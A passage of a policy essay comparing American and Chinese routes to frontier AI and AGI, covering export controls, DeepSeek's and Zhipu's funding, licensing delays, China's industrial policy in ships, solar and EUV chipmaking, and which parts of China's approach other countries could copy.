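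Europe is a slightly useful comparison. It has open markets, money, talent and access to Nvidia's chips, but scaling01 sees no meaningful European interest in competing for the frontier. Private ownership and a supply of chips therefore can't fully explain the American lead, which must also owe something to particular people and investors who decided very early to spend huge sums on large models.

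Comparing the gap before and after each new export control doesn't solve the problem, because developers take months to turn chips into models and other things change in the meantime. The effects of the November 2026 controls on remote computing will be hard to interpret for this reason. EconoTimes has reported that the controls could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, Chinese industrial policy may have very little to do with it.

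Beijing caused some of the shortage itself, however, by holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Officials' wish for self-reliance is central to the state-directed strategy, so that strategy, not American policy, is responsible for whatever Chinese laboratories lost by not having those chips.

### Learning from stronger models

Chinese models improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index from about autumn 2025 to July 2026, even though Chinese laboratories had less computing power. One possible reason is distillation, which here means training on the outputs of stronger American models. Anthropic has several times reported tracing large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. If distillation accounts for much of the progress, Chinese companies have partly relied on American research spending, and we can infer little from their low costs about what it costs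 to reach the frontier first.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much it contributed. scaling01 lists other possible explanations for the faster progress. Catching up is easier when someone else has shown what works, and companies can train specifically for the skills that a well-known index measures. Looking only at the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories also makes Chinese progress look faster.

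*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, something the best American models did about 20 times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason for the gap. This is plausible because American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so their answers would provide few good examples to copy.

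GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. If distillation left Chinese models especially weak at hacking, we would expect GLM-5.2 to lag further in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI judged it only about four months behind in hacking, compared with six months overall.

A lack of good researchers doesn't seem to explain the American lead. China produced 41% of the top AI papers in Stanford's count. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves in 2023 that recent graduates filled most of his core technical jobs. The state deserves some credit for this supply of researchers, since most of China's leading universities are public. But its support for universities is older and broader than its AI strategy, and many of their graduates go on to work in American laboratories.

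### State laboratories and private ones

Comparing state-backed laboratories with private companies within China avoids some of these difficulties, because both face the same export controls and censorship rules and hire from the same universities.

The state-backed laboratories started well. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built its huge WuDao 2.0 model in 2021, before DeepSeek or Moonshot existed. Five years later, companies make all the leading Chinese models. To track the Chinese frontier, scaling01 chose to follow Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory still publish useful research, but neither has a model near the top of the main rankings.

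This is better evidence for private initiative than the comparison between countries, but it is also flawed. The state-backed laboratories have other work, such as testing models for safety and studying robots or the brain, and were not asked to sell the world's best chatbot. There are also far fewer of them than private companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

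The number of competitors on each route matters a great deal when one looks only at winners. Suppose each of 50 start-ups has a 5% chance of producing a leading model, and each of four state-backed laboratories has a 20% chance. Each laboratory is four times as likely to succeed as each start-up, yet there is a 92% chance that at least one start-up will succeed and only a 59% chance that at least one laboratory will. That would be a good reason to let many firms compete, but it wouldn't show that private firms do better research.

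Zhipu falls between the two groups, because it came out of a public university and has state-led investors. CAISI thought its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Zhipu's case suggests that public research was valuable mainly because a company could take it over, raise more money and use it to compete. After Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months. It had earned only $105 million in revenue the year before, and no guidance fund would have been allowed to pay such a high price for research.

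### DeepSeek before and after the state arrived

DeepSeek's money came from the stock market. Liang co-founded High-Flyer in the 2010s to trade shares using machine learning, and the firm bought graphics processors to train its trading models. According to the 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, it had about 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. High-Flyer spent nearly 200 million yuan on its first large cluster and about 1 billion on the second, which used Nvidia's A100 chips.

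High-Flyer already had its chips when the US first restricted A100 sales to China in August 2022, and only a handful of other Chinese companies had as many. Liang has said he bought them largely out of curiosity about what more computing power could do. He doesn't seem to have foreseen the export controls, and his hedge fund wasn't following a government plan when it built one of the country's largest AI clusters.

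Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. The venture capital firms he talked to wanted a product to sell soon, but he wanted to do research first, so High-Flyer paid for it. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, slower chips designed to comply with the first American export rules. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023.

State support played little part in DeepSeek's early years. The company benefited from public universities, reliable electricity and any tax breaks open to Chinese technology firms in general. But officials didn't choose it, and the national AI fund didn't exist when Liang founded it. Officials looking for a national champion in 2023 would more likely have chosen Baidu or a state-backed laboratory.

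The state first invested in 2026, a year after R1 had made the company famous. The first funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about 2% of it from state investors. Nearly all of that share must have come from the national AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan.

The second round's investors, by contrast, included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors by the end of October, 27% of it from the state, according to a Chinese summary of the story published elsewhere. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two securities firms, CICC and CITIC Securities, each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund added 1 billion.

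Across both rounds, state investors have supplied about 19% of the money and technology companies about 42%. The national fund's 2 billion yuan is little more than 1% of the total, so its importance is easy to overstate. Tencent alone has put in 20 billion. The investors in the second round also included the state-owned chipmaker SMIC and the memory-chip company CXMT, which both have a commercial reason to want DeepSeek as a customer.

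DeepSeek is a poor example of what state direction can create, because private money paid for the work that made it famous. It may become a better example of what the state can do with a company that has already succeeded. Training the largest models costs more than High-Flyer could have paid, and state investors made the second funding round significantly larger. They may want something in return, such as more use of Chinese chips, but it is too early to know.

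### What the crackdown and the licence cost

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. In July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data rules. Didi had already given up its New York listing.

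The fines were bearable. Alibaba's was about a third of its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. The damage to confidence was probably much worse. Shares in Chinese technology companies fell steeply, and investors in start-ups could no longer count on being able to sell their stakes on a foreign exchange. All of this happened between the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, when American laboratories were learning how much they could gain from larger models.

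How many months the crackdown delayed Chinese AI is hard to estimate, because lockdowns, the property slump and the first chip controls hit the same companies at around the same time. The crackdown fell mainly on e-commerce, finance, games and tutoring. It didn't stop everyone from taking risks on AI, since High-Flyer built its second cluster during that period.

The effect of the licensing delay is easier to trace. Baidu demonstrated ERNIE on 16 March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after the regulator's rules took effect. For those five and a half months, Baidu lacked most of the ordinary users whose questions and complaints help improve a chatbot. ChatGPT, by comparison, reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release.

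During the wait, Baidu let selected business customers try the model and released an improved version in June. It lost its lead over domestic rivals, because the regulator cleared several of them, including Zhipu and MiniMax, at about the same time as Baidu. It didn't lose the home market to OpenAI, because ChatGPT wasn't officially available in China. The delay therefore hurt Baidu more than it hurt Chinese AI, and may even have helped younger companies that needed a few more months.

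Regulators delayed the release of a chatbot for almost as long as today's gap between the two countries' best models, but the delay shouldn't be blamed for the gap. It didn't hold up the training of the chatbot's successors, and companies have since released dozens of models under the same rules.

### The American state's share

The American route also depends on government, but officials have mostly funded research and chip manufacturing and let companies decide what to build with them. In the late 1970s, the US Air Force funded the project at the University of Massachusetts where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began to develop modern reinforcement learning. AI laboratories now use that technique to train models to reason and to work as agents. American national laboratories did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips.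 In 2022 Congress provided $39 billion in grants to build chip factories in the United States.

Government contracts played a smaller part. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of what the four biggest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Contracts this small can influence what a laboratory offers the military, but they can't explain why it has the best model.

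Export controls matter much more to the comparison with China. They don't improve American models, but they make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. Government policy is therefore responsible for part of the gap that people usually cite as proof that markets work. Washington's ability to enforce the controls also depends partly on its past research spending, because the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines uses American technology.

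The United States is still not state-directed, because private firms decided to pursue AGI and have paid for nearly all of the training. But half a century of public research and four years of trade restrictions also contributed to the American lead.

### A lead built on borrowing

The market-led route has become a financial risk for people who have nothing to do with AI. Reuters' "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" reports that in late November 2026 the Bank warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures.

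Financing is circular when the same companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of the company's chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales, its shares rise, and the laboratory looks better funded, although no money has yet come from people who use AI. If the laboratory later can't find enough paying customers, the chipmaker loses its investment and its sales. Banks and pension funds that lent to either company may also lose money.

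The borrowing may prove sensible, since more than a billion people use AI and profits from it could cover the debt. But if those profits arrive even two or three years later than investors expect, investors could stop lending before then. American laboratories would then have trouble paying for the computing power their lead depends on, however good their researchers were.

China's system also wastes money, on duplicated data centres and failed local funds, and its private AI companies are vulnerable to a crash elsewhere. Zhipu's shares lost three-quarters of their value in the summer of 2026 without a crisis in America. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round while still raising the money, partly because Nvidia's chips kept getting more expensive and partly to have cash if the AI boom ended.

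## Does China's record in other industries carry over to AGI?

China's government has often put huge amounts of money and effort into industries it considers important. It built nuclear weapons while the country was very poor, and Chinese companies now lead the world in solar panels and shipbuilding. But China is still well behind in advanced chips after more than a decade of heavy state investment. Comparing these cases gives some idea of how well the same methods might work for AGI.

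### Two bombs, one satellite

"Two bombs, one satellite" is the Chinese name for the weapons and space programme that Mao Zedong's government began in the 1950s. Soviet advisers trained Chinese scientists and helped plan nuclear facilities until Moscow withdrew the advisers in 1960. From 1962 a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could demand people and materials from any ministry. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

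Historians have only rough estimates of what the programme cost. It continued through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how Mao also persecuted scientists and closed schools and universities across the country. The state protected the programme but badly damaged the education system that should have trained scientists for other projects.

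The atomic bomb was hard to build, but it was an unusually clear goal. The United States had shown in 1945 that it was possible, and a successful test would be unmistakable. China also needed only a small number of weapons, so the cost of each one hardly mattered.

Zhu Song-chun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) told high-level state bodies that his AGI project was as important as the weapons programme, according to CSET. CSET counted about 30 top scientists whom BIGAI had recruited after they studied at leading American and British universities, which is a strong team for a research laboratory but tiny for a national mobilisation. Zhu may have chosen the comparison mainly because officials admire the weapons programme.

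### Solar panels and electric cars

In solar panels and electric cars, the state left most of the work to private companies. *China scaling AI like platform company* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares the state to a firm like Apple, which builds a platform and lets others compete on it. The government chooses the general direction, sets up zones for experiments, coordinates technical standards and helps companies find customers. Until the end of 2022, it also subsidized electric car purchases.

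Chinese companies now control more than 80% of the solar supply chain, and BYD has overtaken Tesla as the largest maker of electric cars. But many solar companies are struggling financially, and a price war has cut into BYD's profits. The government has sometimes intervened to limit what it calls "excessive competition". Yang and Zhang argue that company profits are not the main measure of success in this system, because the country gains cheap products and complete supply chains even when shareholders do badly.

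The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, doubts that even electric cars have been a success. It also says that failures greatly outnumber successes in Chinese industries such as aircraft and semiconductors. The number of failures matters less than their cost, since one very valuable industry could make up for many bad investments. But judging the system only by BYD and solar panels leaves out most of the bad investments.

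Solar panels already worked when Chinese companies took over the market, mainly by making them much more cheaply. American Affairs suggests something similar could happen in AI, because China became a rival to the United States by selling good-enough products at very low prices. This forecast is reasonable for the AI market but less so for AGI. Many customers will choose a solar panel that is 90% as good if it is half the price, but a low price doesn't make a model AGI if it can do only 90% of what people can do.

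### Ships

China built less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. The Five-Year Plan for 2006 to 2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and the government set targets of 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. Shipyards met both targets several years early, and China overtook Japan and South Korea.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, tried to work out what this cost. The government did not publish its subsidies, so they inferred them from data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014. They modelled how owners decide whether to open a yard, expand it, build ships or close. They then estimated the yards' costs before and after the policy began, compared them with costs in other countries where they could, and treated the unexplained savings as subsidies. Finally, they simulated the industry with different subsidies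 switched on and off.

They estimated total subsidies at 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion, in the prices of 2000:

| Subsidy | Example | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| For opening a shipyard | Cheap land | 431 |
| For building ships | Cheap steel, export credit | 156 |
| For expanding a shipyard | Cheap long-term loans | 37 |

China's shipbuilding policy raised investment by 140% and the number of new shipyards by 120%. It increased China's share of the world market by more than 40%, but 70% of that growth came at the expense of Japan and South Korea. For every 100 yuan of subsidy, shipbuilders gained only 18 yuan in lifetime profits.

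Profits leave out some of the benefits. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the extra ships lowered freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by 5%, or $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. But extra trade is not the same as extra income, and they did not estimate how much better off the trade made the country. The navy may have benefited too, because some state-owned yards build both warships and merchant ships.

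The subsidies for opening new yards were the most wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient companies that were often idle. Returns improved after around 2013, when the government limited support to a "White List" of approved yards, although the list favored state-owned companies over some more efficient ones. Expanding during a slump would have been almost twice as effective at raising profits as expanding during a boom, when costs are higher.

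The warning about booms probably applies to AI, since Chinese companies are building data centres at a time when servers with Nvidia's chips have tripled in price. The warning about new companies may not apply, because an extra AI start-up might try a method nobody else has thought of, whereas an extra shipyard builds much the same ships as the others.

### Chips

The semiconductor "Big Fund" raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, about 687 billion, is similar to the shipbuilding subsidies before adjusting for inflation, but the fund buys shares and is meant to recover its money. It has backed the chipmaker SMIC and the memory-chip company YMTC. Despite a corruption scandal, the fund has helped build an industry that can make useful AI processors, though not enough. How much of this growth it caused is hard to say, because American export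 controls also pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers.

The main bottleneck is lithography, in which light with a shorter wavelength can print finer circuits. The Dutch company ASML sells China immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water under the lens. It has never delivered China an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

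Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a fault. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and every exposure has a 98% chance of coming out right. About 82% of the chips will work with one exposure per layer, but only about 45% will work with four.

China has recently started making its own immersion DUV machines. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported in July that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun production, and that SMIC and two other chipmakers were due to receive the first machines by the end of the year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Li described the step more cautiously, as a move towards limited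 commercial use, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026).

The forecasters were too pessimistic about China's first machines, but they may still be right about commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

EUV is much harder. ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce the light, then direct it with extremely smooth mirrors. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. StratNews Global, which carried the story, says the prototype came from a secret six-year government project. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, and the builders used parts from older ASML machines that they found on the second-hand market. The project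 is part of the national chip strategy, which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang runs.

The Shenzhen machine can produce EUV light but had not made a working chip when James wrote in August 2026. According to Asia Times, the project employs thousands of engineers, and the government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* identifies the optics as a major obstacle, because China has struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

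In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source. It said that 90% of the parts were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. The source produced 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML had reached about 250 watts by 2017.

Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects face pressure to show results, and that announcing a prototype can attract more funding even when the equipment is far from ready. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspected that the announcements were also meant to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless.

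The most recent estimate comes from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who said in late November that the lack of EUV had left China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Fouquet knows the technology well, but his company also sells older machines to China, and he argues that keeping a reasonable lead is better than cutting the country off. A large gap supports his case that the existing limits are strict enough.

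ASML is also increasing its deliveries while China tries to catch up. It delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. If it meets those targets, the rest of the world will have gained about 190 machines in three years, perhaps before China's first EUV machine makes a chip.

### Does the money make companies better?

Individual cases can mislead because people tend to choose famous ones. Studies that cover many industries have found high costs and little improvement in productivity.

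*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, uses companies' financial reports and the land registry to estimate that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land add up to about 4% of China's economic output each year. Using a model of the economy, it also estimates that industrial policy lowered China's productivity by about 1.2% by sending workers and capital to the wrong places. Subsidies tended to make companies produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers made them produce too little.

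These two percentages measure different things. In an economy of 135 trillion yuan, about the size of China's in 2024, 4% would be 5.4 trillion yuan, most of which moves from the government to companies, so the country still has it. The 1.2% productivity loss would mean losing about 1.6 trillion yuan of goods and services that the same workers and capital could have produced. This kind of estimate leaves out the value of a secure supply of chips or a future invention. A government that expected AGI to transform the economy might accept a 1.2% loss, but only if its policies made AGI more likely.

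*Picking Winners* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examines whether subsidies go to more productive companies or make companies more productive. Since 2007, companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges have had to report the cash they receive from government. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The paper estimates each company's productivity by comparing its sales with what others in its industry would sell using the same amount of labor, assets and materials. It then tests whether more productive companies received more money the following year, and how productivity changed after companies were paid.

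Subsidies went disproportionately to larger and more profitable companies, but also to less productive ones. Their productivity then fell slightly. Even subsidies for research and innovation had no measurable effect on productivity or on companies' research spending. Employment rose a little in the year of the subsidy, which suggests that officials may have cared more about jobs. In interviews, managers and consultants described brokers who find subsidies for companies and fill in the forms, usually for a share of the money. Some managers may not have known what the subsidies were supposed to achieve.

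Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. Officials may have given money to companies whose productivity was already falling, in which case the subsidies didn't cause the decline. The data also cover only cash payments to listed companies, and most AI start-ups are unlisted. A laboratory that spent five years on research before selling anything would look very unproductive by this measure, even if the research was excellent.

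Research on smaller companies is more divided. Branstetter and colleagues cite work finding that grants from Innofund, a national programme for small technology companies, went to more productive companies and raised their productivity further. Another study used the programme's internal records and found that winning a grant had no effect on a company's survival, patents or ability to raise venture capital.

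### Does AGI meet the same conditions?

State direction has a better record when the target is known, progress is measurable, and scale and cost decide who wins.

| Case | Known target? | Measurable progress? | Do scale and cost decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and satellite | Yes | Yes | Scale helped, cost hardly mattered |
| Solar panels and electric cars | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Ships | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
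| EUV machines | Yes | Yes | Only after the first one works |
| AGI | Partly | Partly | Scale may, low cost probably won't |

The conditions don't fully explain the record. Chinese engineers know what an EUV machine has to do and have taken parts from real ASML machines, but they still can't make chips with one. Some technologies are hard to copy because much of the skill they require comes from years of making very precise parts and keeping them working together.

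China has also succeeded without knowing exactly what it was looking for. In 1967 the government began a secret military project to find a new malaria drug. Scientists tested large numbers of chemicals and traditional remedies, and Tu Youyou's team discovered artemisinin, which later won her a Nobel Prize. Nobody could have specified the drug in advance, but good measurement can make up for an uncertain target, and the researchers could find out fairly quickly whether an extract killed the parasites in infected animals.

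China's record is more encouraging about reaching AGI second than about reaching it first. Chinese AI laboratories have usually had American models released six to nine months earlier as a target, and they would lose that guide if they caught up. If an American company built AGI first, China would know that AGI was possible but not exactly how to make it, roughly as it did with the atomic bomb after 1945. AGI might be easier to copy than an EUV machine, because researchers can learn from a model's outputs and published papers without having to make perfect mirrors.

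Measuring progress is harder for AGI than for ships. A shipbuilding industry that has reached half its tonnage target is halfway there. GPT-5 scored 57% on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, but that doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to AGI, because the missing abilities might need a method nobody has invented. Officials could reward laboratories for high scores, as they rewarded shipyards for output. But laboratories can train their models on public tests, so scores might rise without much progress toward AGI.

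### Is the rest a construction project?

Optimists argue that AI companies already know how to make better models and now mostly need to make them bigger. More computing power has repeatedly produced more capable systems. If that continues up to AGI, much of the remaining work is building power stations, data centres and chip factories, which looks far more like shipbuilding than basic research. American Affairs argues that competing at the frontier now requires coordinating talent, data, energy and computing power on a scale that only the United States and China can manage.

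China has done well on electricity and buildings, but its trouble with chips is a serious problem for the argument that its industrial record carries over to AGI. If computing power decides who builds AGI, China's chances depend heavily on the industry where state direction has so far worked least well. The argument is stronger for a country that can already buy Nvidia's chips and lacks only the electricity and buildings to run them.

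Timing also matters, because state direction could be a poor way to reach AGI first if it comes soon but a fairly good way to stay competitive if it takes longer. If larger models lead to AGI by 2030, a Chinese EUV machine that made its first chips in 2028 would probably come too late, because factories would need years more to produce large numbers of processors. If AGI takes until 2040, China may have enough time even on Fouquet's estimate.

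With robots, the state can also help supply data. Yang and Zhang describe government-backed trials that speed up adoption and collect data from machines at work. Baidu received the first permits for fully driverless commercial taxis in 2022, and within three years Chinese companies were running robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities and abroad. Officials have also brought together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to agree on standards for humanoid robots. This support would help a great deal if general intelligence came from improving robots step by step, but there is little evidence yet that it will.

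### Safe projects and competing bets

Sceptics reply that nobody knows whether bigger models will be enough to reach AGI, and that officials are bad at funding research that may fail. The economic studies partly support them. In Branstetter's data, government money went to large, profitable companies, and the shipbuilding White List favoured state-owned ones. If something goes wrong, officials can defend choosing an established company more easily than backing a hedge fund's side project like DeepSeek.

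Local officials also copy one another. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford summary of work by Fang, Li and Lu, reports that companies in cities that imitate other cities' industrial policies have lower revenues, profits and productivity. Copying is even more wasteful when the right method is unknown. If ten cities each support a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one will work is 65%, compared with 10% if all ten support the same approach.

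Private companies in China have beaten the state to useful inventions before. In 1984 Wan Runnan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped start the country's first private computer company. Bequelin writes that it quickly overtook state-led efforts to develop software for typing Chinese characters, then sold its products to ministries and state-owned companies. But Wan had been employed by the state. Around the same time, the academy also set up a small pattern-recognition laboratory that helped lay the foundations of AI in China. Officials can evidently support research with no obvious product, at least when it is cheap.

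China's system also tolerates more disagreement about AI than the word "plan" suggests. State-backed BIGAI works on what it calls "small data, big task" research instead of building large language models, drawing on neuroscience to try to get more intelligence out of fewer examples. Shenzhen alone has more than 57,000 robotics-related businesses, according to American Affairs. Many probably make similar products, but some will try things that no ministry would have chosen.

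Tolerating a bet on AGI takes far fewer resources than backing it fully. Beijing considers EUV lithography essential, so it has assigned thousands of engineers to the project, set a deadline and had Huawei coordinate the work. There is no public evidence of a similar programme for AGI. One could exist, since the EUV project also stayed secret for years, but a large AGI programme would need many advanced chips, and Beijing has been turning those away.

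## Could another country copy China's approach, and should it?

A country that launched a large AGI programme would go beyond anything China is publicly known to have done. It could instead copy how China builds up its electricity supply, subsidises computing, opens trial zones or supports open models. Some of these policies would work almost anywhere, but others depend on the Communist Party's control over officials and banks, or on the size of the Chinese market.

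### What another country could take

| Part of China's approach | What it relies on in China | Could another country copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning power and data centres together | Quick permits and a state-run grid | Yes, if it changes its permit rules |
| Public computing power | City and national subsidies | Yes, but not easily at frontier scale |
| Trial sites for applications | Local permission and shared standards | Yes |
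| Support for open-weight models | Subsidies, and companies that want users | Yes |
| Officials' careers tied to national priorities | Party control of appointments | Not in a democracy |
| Directed bank lending | State ownership of the largest banks | Partly, through a development bank |
| Rivalry between provinces | Promotions and matching funds | Partly |
| Learning from a very large home market | 1.4 billion people and a huge manufacturing industry | Only a few countries could |

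China's approach to electricity is probably the most useful part to copy for AGI, at least for a country that can already buy good chips. American Affairs points out that the United States regulates construction heavily and software lightly, while China does roughly the opposite. It suggests putting very large data centres on federal land in the western states, near long-distance power lines and fibre-optic cables. The federal government would first have to resolve the overlapping powers of regional grid operators and state utility commissions, which would be difficult but would not require one-party rule.

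Americans have reasons to improve their energy infrastructure that don't depend on China's example. *The Build More Agenda*, from the Build America Caucus, a group of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, proposes doubling what existing power lines can carry and letting the public follow every major federal energy permit online. It argues for these changes mainly on the basis of household bills.

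Public computing power is easy to provide, but expensive at the scale AGI research needs. If an advanced chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 billion buys 500 million chip-hours. A government could use that to run 100,000 chips for about seven months and train one large model, or it could give $200,000, about the value of a standard Chinese voucher, to each of 5,000 research groups and start-ups. China's cities have mostly helped many small users. A government that wanted AGI would probably have to pay for the one large model, and officials would have to decide who trained it.

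Trial sites are easier to copy. Any government can open a district to driverless taxis, and the European Union's AI Act already requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision. China's control over the resulting data is harder to copy. Yang and Zhang report that new Chinese rules restrict sending car data abroad, and that such rules have delayed Tesla's driver-assistance system in China. Tesla has good reason to accept this in a market as large as China's, but it might leave a small country that imposed the same rules.

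Other countries could also readily copy China's support for open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how Chinese companies give their models away, developers around the world adapt them, and the adaptations attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The state helps by subsidising access to finished models, and three inland provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half.

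American legislators now want something similar. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the United States had no open-weight model to match China's on price and performance. It called for an "American Alternative". The proposal responds to models China already produces, and the investigators had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of them.

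Copying the approach would also carry a security risk. The same report warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that the model is very good at breaking into computer systems. An equally capable American open model would have the same weakness.

### What depends on the Party

An article in American Affairs describes what the United States would look like if it adopted China's whole system. New York, Miami, San Francisco and Boston would offer computing vouchers and run investment funds worth billions. The federal government would steer data centres to Montana and Wyoming and set deadlines for private companies to adopt AI. The article acknowledges that many Americans would find this "incoherent or tyrannical".

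The pressure on officials would be the hardest part to copy. A Chinese mayor who ignores AI+ risks his next promotion, but an American governor answers to voters, who may care more about their electricity bills. Dozens of American states already compete for data centres with tax breaks, so American Affairs slightly overstates the difference when it says that provincial rivalry has no American equivalent. But those states want investment and jobs for themselves and have no particular reason to follow a national AI plan. The closest federal scheme American Affairs identifies made regions compete for science grants, and Congress spread the money thinly to please many districts.

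A democracy might be no worse off without some of this pressure, since in China it also produced half-empty data centres in places that had no use for them.

Directed lending is easier to imitate on a small scale. Germany's state development bank, KfW, can lend cheaply for power plants or factory equipment, though it can't set quotas for private banks. South Korea directed bank credit on a large scale from the 1960s, but under a military government that had taken control of the banks.

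Market size matters most for robots and other AI that learns from physical work. Luong describes a second loop, in which factories use cheap open models and produce data that improves them. American export controls barely affect this loop because it needs fewer advanced chips. India, the United States or the European Union might get a lot out of it, but a country with few factories couldn't, however good its policies were.

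### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for state-led AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners approved the report.

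The plan had two main parts. The government would sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under American defence supply rules. A chipmaker with a DX-rated order has to fill it before its other orders, even those placed earlier.

The Commission was less careful about the goal. It defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched humans would meet the first requirement but not the second.

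It also offered little evidence that China was in the race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the report's key findings on AI don't describe a Chinese AGI programme, only "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models, and they put the United States ahead in models and computing power.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it to Axios (2025) a few months later. He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. Some caution is reasonable, but no evidence could count against this assumption, and it would justify a crash programme in almost any technology.

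Kuiken took his method from American history, pointing out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both relied on contracts with industry. The Commission was therefore proposing to respond to what it feared China was doing with a method that did not come from China.

Luong, a policy analyst on the Commission's own staff, later described China quite differently. She writes that China's theory of AI leadership is based on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than on one breakthrough model. She leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because it lacked chips.

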